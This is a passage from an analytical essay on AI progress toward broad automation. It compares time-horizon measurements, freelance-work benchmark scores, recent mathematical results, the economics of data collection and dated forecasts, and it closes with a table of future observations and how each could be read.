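| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is far below a working week, but it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's. The 80% horizon hardly changed. On these figures, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The short horizons are extrapolations well below the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

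Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam used models' scores on a general capability index to estimate their horizons on METR's scale. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes and found that it grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

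One explanation is that models lack whatever makes people dependable. Another is that many real assignments are unclear or impossible as written, an objection that Naam also considers. If 15% of short assignments were impossible to finish without asking a question, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time. Researchers may also have delegated harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. A fair comparison would give new employees the same written assignments and forbid them to ask questions.

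Success also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. Programmers who write that code might reasonably say that AI can't yet do their job, even though it does well elsewhere in the same company.

### Results on freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring broad automation because it covers many kinds of work. Its 240 real freelance projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total at more than 6,000 hours and $140,000, so the average project took a professional about 25 hours and cost about $600. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's version,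 and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out. About eight months later, The Decoder reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The best agent's odds of success (successes divided by failures) had risen about 7.5-fold. If they kept growing at that rate, the top score would pass 50% in early 2027. This is a poor forecast because it rests on only two points, but later results can be compared with it.

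Part of the increase came from better scaffolding, which still counts in favour of known methods because developers have used scaffolding for years. But the scores are still low. A week is longer than the average project, so a model with a week-long horizon would complete more than half of the projects if it did as well at freelance work as at METR's software tasks. No score has been available for a model with a horizon that long, and a few very long projects may pull the average up, but the gap between that expected completion rate and the actual scores looks too large for either to explain fully.

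Even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would not amount to broad automation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index and two other sets of professional computer tasks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. However, the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so we can't yet tell from that benchmark whether the newest models continue the trend.

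### Which failures persist?

Average scores can rise even if one kind of mistake never goes away. If a kind of mistake persists through several generations of models while others become rare, it may well be one that scale can't fix.

In April 2025 Erdil's candidate was unfamiliar video games. Anthropic's Claude had tried to play *Pokémon Red*, an old game that people have written about at length. Claude could probably have told a player how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, yet it got stuck there for 48 hours. Patel suggested it only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, but Erdil doubted this was easy.

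That weakness now looks less permanent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9%. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the organisation behind the test recorded 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's model and 62.7% with its standard software. If the adapter does only what any general-purpose agent would need, the higher score is fairer. If it suits this test in particular, the lower score is a better guide to the model's performance on other games. Either score is strong evidence that the model can play some unfamiliar games, though small puzzles are much easier than a commercial game that takes dozens of hours.

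Judgement is a stronger candidate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Even here, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The limit doesn't look fixed, but slow improvement is hard to distinguish from no improvement when the scores depend on opinion. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

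The benchmarks above can't show whether models learn on the job, because they consist of separate tasks. A direct test would give a new employee and two copies of a model the same job for six months and count each one's mistakes every month. One copy would keep its notes, and the other would lose them every night. If the employee's mistakes fell by half and those of the copy that kept its notes fell about as much, notes would be a good enough substitute for human-like learning in that job. If the two copies did equally well throughout, the notes would be useless, and a better model could make fewer mistakes from the start but still not learn from its notes.

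Physical tasks matter less here because an AI system could do most computer work without physical skill. Erdil complained that he couldn't ask Claude to pick up a cup, and in January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that robots were still far from human physical skill. Such failures may still reveal something about how efficiently AI learns.

### Can recorded work replace human-like learning?

A model that learns less efficiently than a person could still learn a job if developers gave it enough data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras. Four months of this would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation.

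Whether that is enough depends on how much more experience a model needs than a person does. The table assumes that a person learns a job in one year and that recording each worker costs $10,000. It shows what it would take to record an occupation in four months, and what 500 occupations would cost.

| Experience needed, compared with a person | Workers to record | Cost per occupation | Cost for 500 occupations |
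|---|---|---|---|
| 333 times | 1,000 | $10 million | $5 billion |
| 1,000 times | 3,000 | $30 million | $15 billion |
| 10,000 times | 30,000 | $300 million | $150 billion |
| 50,000 times | 150,000 | $1.5 billion | $750 billion |

Patel's estimates for driving were 1,000 to 10,000 times, and his lowest estimate for language was 50,000 times. At 1,000 times, recording work looks clearly affordable. Even spending $150 billion could pay off, since wages for computer work are trillions of dollars a year. At 50,000 times, many occupations wouldn't have enough people to record. A pre-trained model may need much less data than these ratios imply, because its training already covered a good deal about most jobs.

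Recording also can't supply much data on skills that only one or two people have, such as how a particular laboratory prepares its slides. Forethought accepts that AI would have to learn these more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the work. To do that, a model would have to learn from little experience, which is the ability in question.

Forethought doesn't expect today's learning methods to be enough for this. It expects AI to automate AI research first, and then to find a method that learns from as little data as a person does, or less. It sees four ways this could happen:

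- better algorithms for training a model from scratch
- better learning within the context window, probably with the model storing its own internal "thoughts" instead of words
- synthetic data that the AI produces from a small amount of real experience
- an entirely new approach to learning

At least two of these could count as new ideas. Forethought's argument is therefore more a reason to think AI would find a missing idea quickly than a reason to think no idea is missing.

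A method that AI developed on digital tasks might not work in ordinary jobs, but Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than the models they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method worked for both games, and the transformer works for images and sound as well as text. This is a good point, though Erdil's warning about AlphaZero also applies, since its method did poorly on mathematics.

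Models learned about the transformer from millions of explanations and programs, which a new method would also lack at first. Forethought argues that AI would therefore start out worse at using its own inventions than older human ones, and calls the resulting delay a "paradigm tax". It expects this and other data shortages to slow progress, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time a software-driven intelligence explosion takes.

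Companies might also refuse to hand over data about their work, since an AI trained on it could help their competitors. Forethought argues that an AI developer could pay them very well, or train a separate model that only the company supplying the data can use. Separate models would learn more slowly, because each would have less data. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion. If firms did refuse, automation would stall because developers lacked permission to use the data, and outsiders could easily mistake that for a limit of the technology.

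### Checking predictions against events

Dated predictions are useful because nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit the outcome. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, made one on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the forecast for the end of the year as 24 hours, with an 80% chance of being below about 40. By March, Cotra already thought this too cautious because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. If the working week that Faisal reports means 40 hours, the November result was near the top of Cotra's range. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but progress on software clearly didn't slow as it would have if known methods were running out.

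Erdil's prediction about booking flights has probably come true, although the date is uncertain. OpenAI's examples of GPT-6 Astra's abilities include searching for a flat and arranging an appointment at a government office. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. As Erdil argued beforehand, booking flights is a modest achievement compared with doing a whole job.

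Besiroglu told Patel he would expect automation much sooner if, for example, an AI could download a game released after its training and play it to the end, with no guides or earlier versions to learn from. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this ability, but its games are much shorter and simpler, so it doesn't settle whether AI can meet Besiroglu's condition.

His other condition was revenue of around $500 billion for OpenAI. He thought $100 billion was fairly likely, perhaps 40%, but said reaching it wouldn't change his mind much. In the survey that Orrell summarises, US firms expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. If every US employer spent that much on each of about 160 million workers, the total would be $320 billion, shared among all suppliers. OpenAI also sells to consumers and to other countries, but $500 billion for one company still looks far off. Reaching that figure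 would be good evidence that AI is broadly useful, but falling short could simply mean that businesses are slow to adopt it.

Mathematics has changed the most since that interview. Erdil said then that he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept even slightly interesting to a mathematician. He also found it remarkable that models that knew so much never made interesting connections between fields. By November 2026, VentureBeat had reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Three days after that proof came out, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released machine-checked proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different.

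These results make Erdil's view that models are uncreative look out of date, but they don't quite meet his challenge, since people had posed both problems decades earlier. The Riemann proof first appeared as about 17 million lines of computer code, without a conventional paper. It may well contain new concepts, but mathematicians can't take an interest in them until they find and understand them. Other researchers have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines, which should make this easier.

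Erdil and Besiroglu also had a reason to expect rapid progress in mathematics: Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI often finds easy what people find hard, and the reverse. Besiroglu attributes this to evolution, which had little time to improve recent human skills such as advanced mathematics but a very long time to improve perception and movement. If he is right, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence of how soon AI could run an office. Mathematics is therefore a poor test of their forecast of automation around 2045, and the unseen game is a fairer one.

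Hassabis uses a different standard for AGI, which requires true invention. For him, that includes posing a breakthrough conjecture but not proving an old one. In January 2026 he said that AI systems were "nowhere near" true invention. The closest candidate is a paper in which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, working with GPT-6 Astra, proposed a quantum theory of gravity. However, physicists are still disputing the theory, and a person led the work. VentureBeat concludes that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies.

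Hassabis's statement was fair when he made it, although "nowhere near" already looks too strong for December. In late November, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, moved his forecast for human-level AI earlier after keeping it unchanged for nearly two decades. Broad automation doesn't depend on the outcome, because very few computer jobs require inventions of this kind.

### What future results would mean

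The table lists results that could appear over the next few years, along with the most likely reason each could mislead.

| Possible observation | View it would favour | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The Remote Labor Index passes 50% in 2027 as developers scale up published methods | Compute is enough from here | An unpublished idea |
| The index stalls well below 50% while training compute keeps growing | An idea is missing | Poor scaffolding for unusual software |
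| Agents' 80% horizon on companies' own work stays under an hour for several more generations | An idea is missing | Unclear assignments, or staff delegating harder work |
| Models improve quickly in occupations with recorded work and hardly at all elsewhere | Data matters most | Developers record the easiest occupations first |
| Over six months in one job, a model with notes improves as much as a new employee | Existing methods are enough | A job with unusually good written records |
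| A new training method raises a stalled score without more compute | A few ideas make compute usable | Better data introduced at the same time |
| A model finishes a newly released commercial game with standard software | Existing methods are enough | A close resemblance to older games |
| AI poses a conjecture or theory that specialists adopt | None, for broad automation; it would count towards Hassabis's AGI | A person chose the direction |
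| Firms adopt AI slowly even where it matches their staff in trials | None | Cost, law, habit or reluctance to share data |
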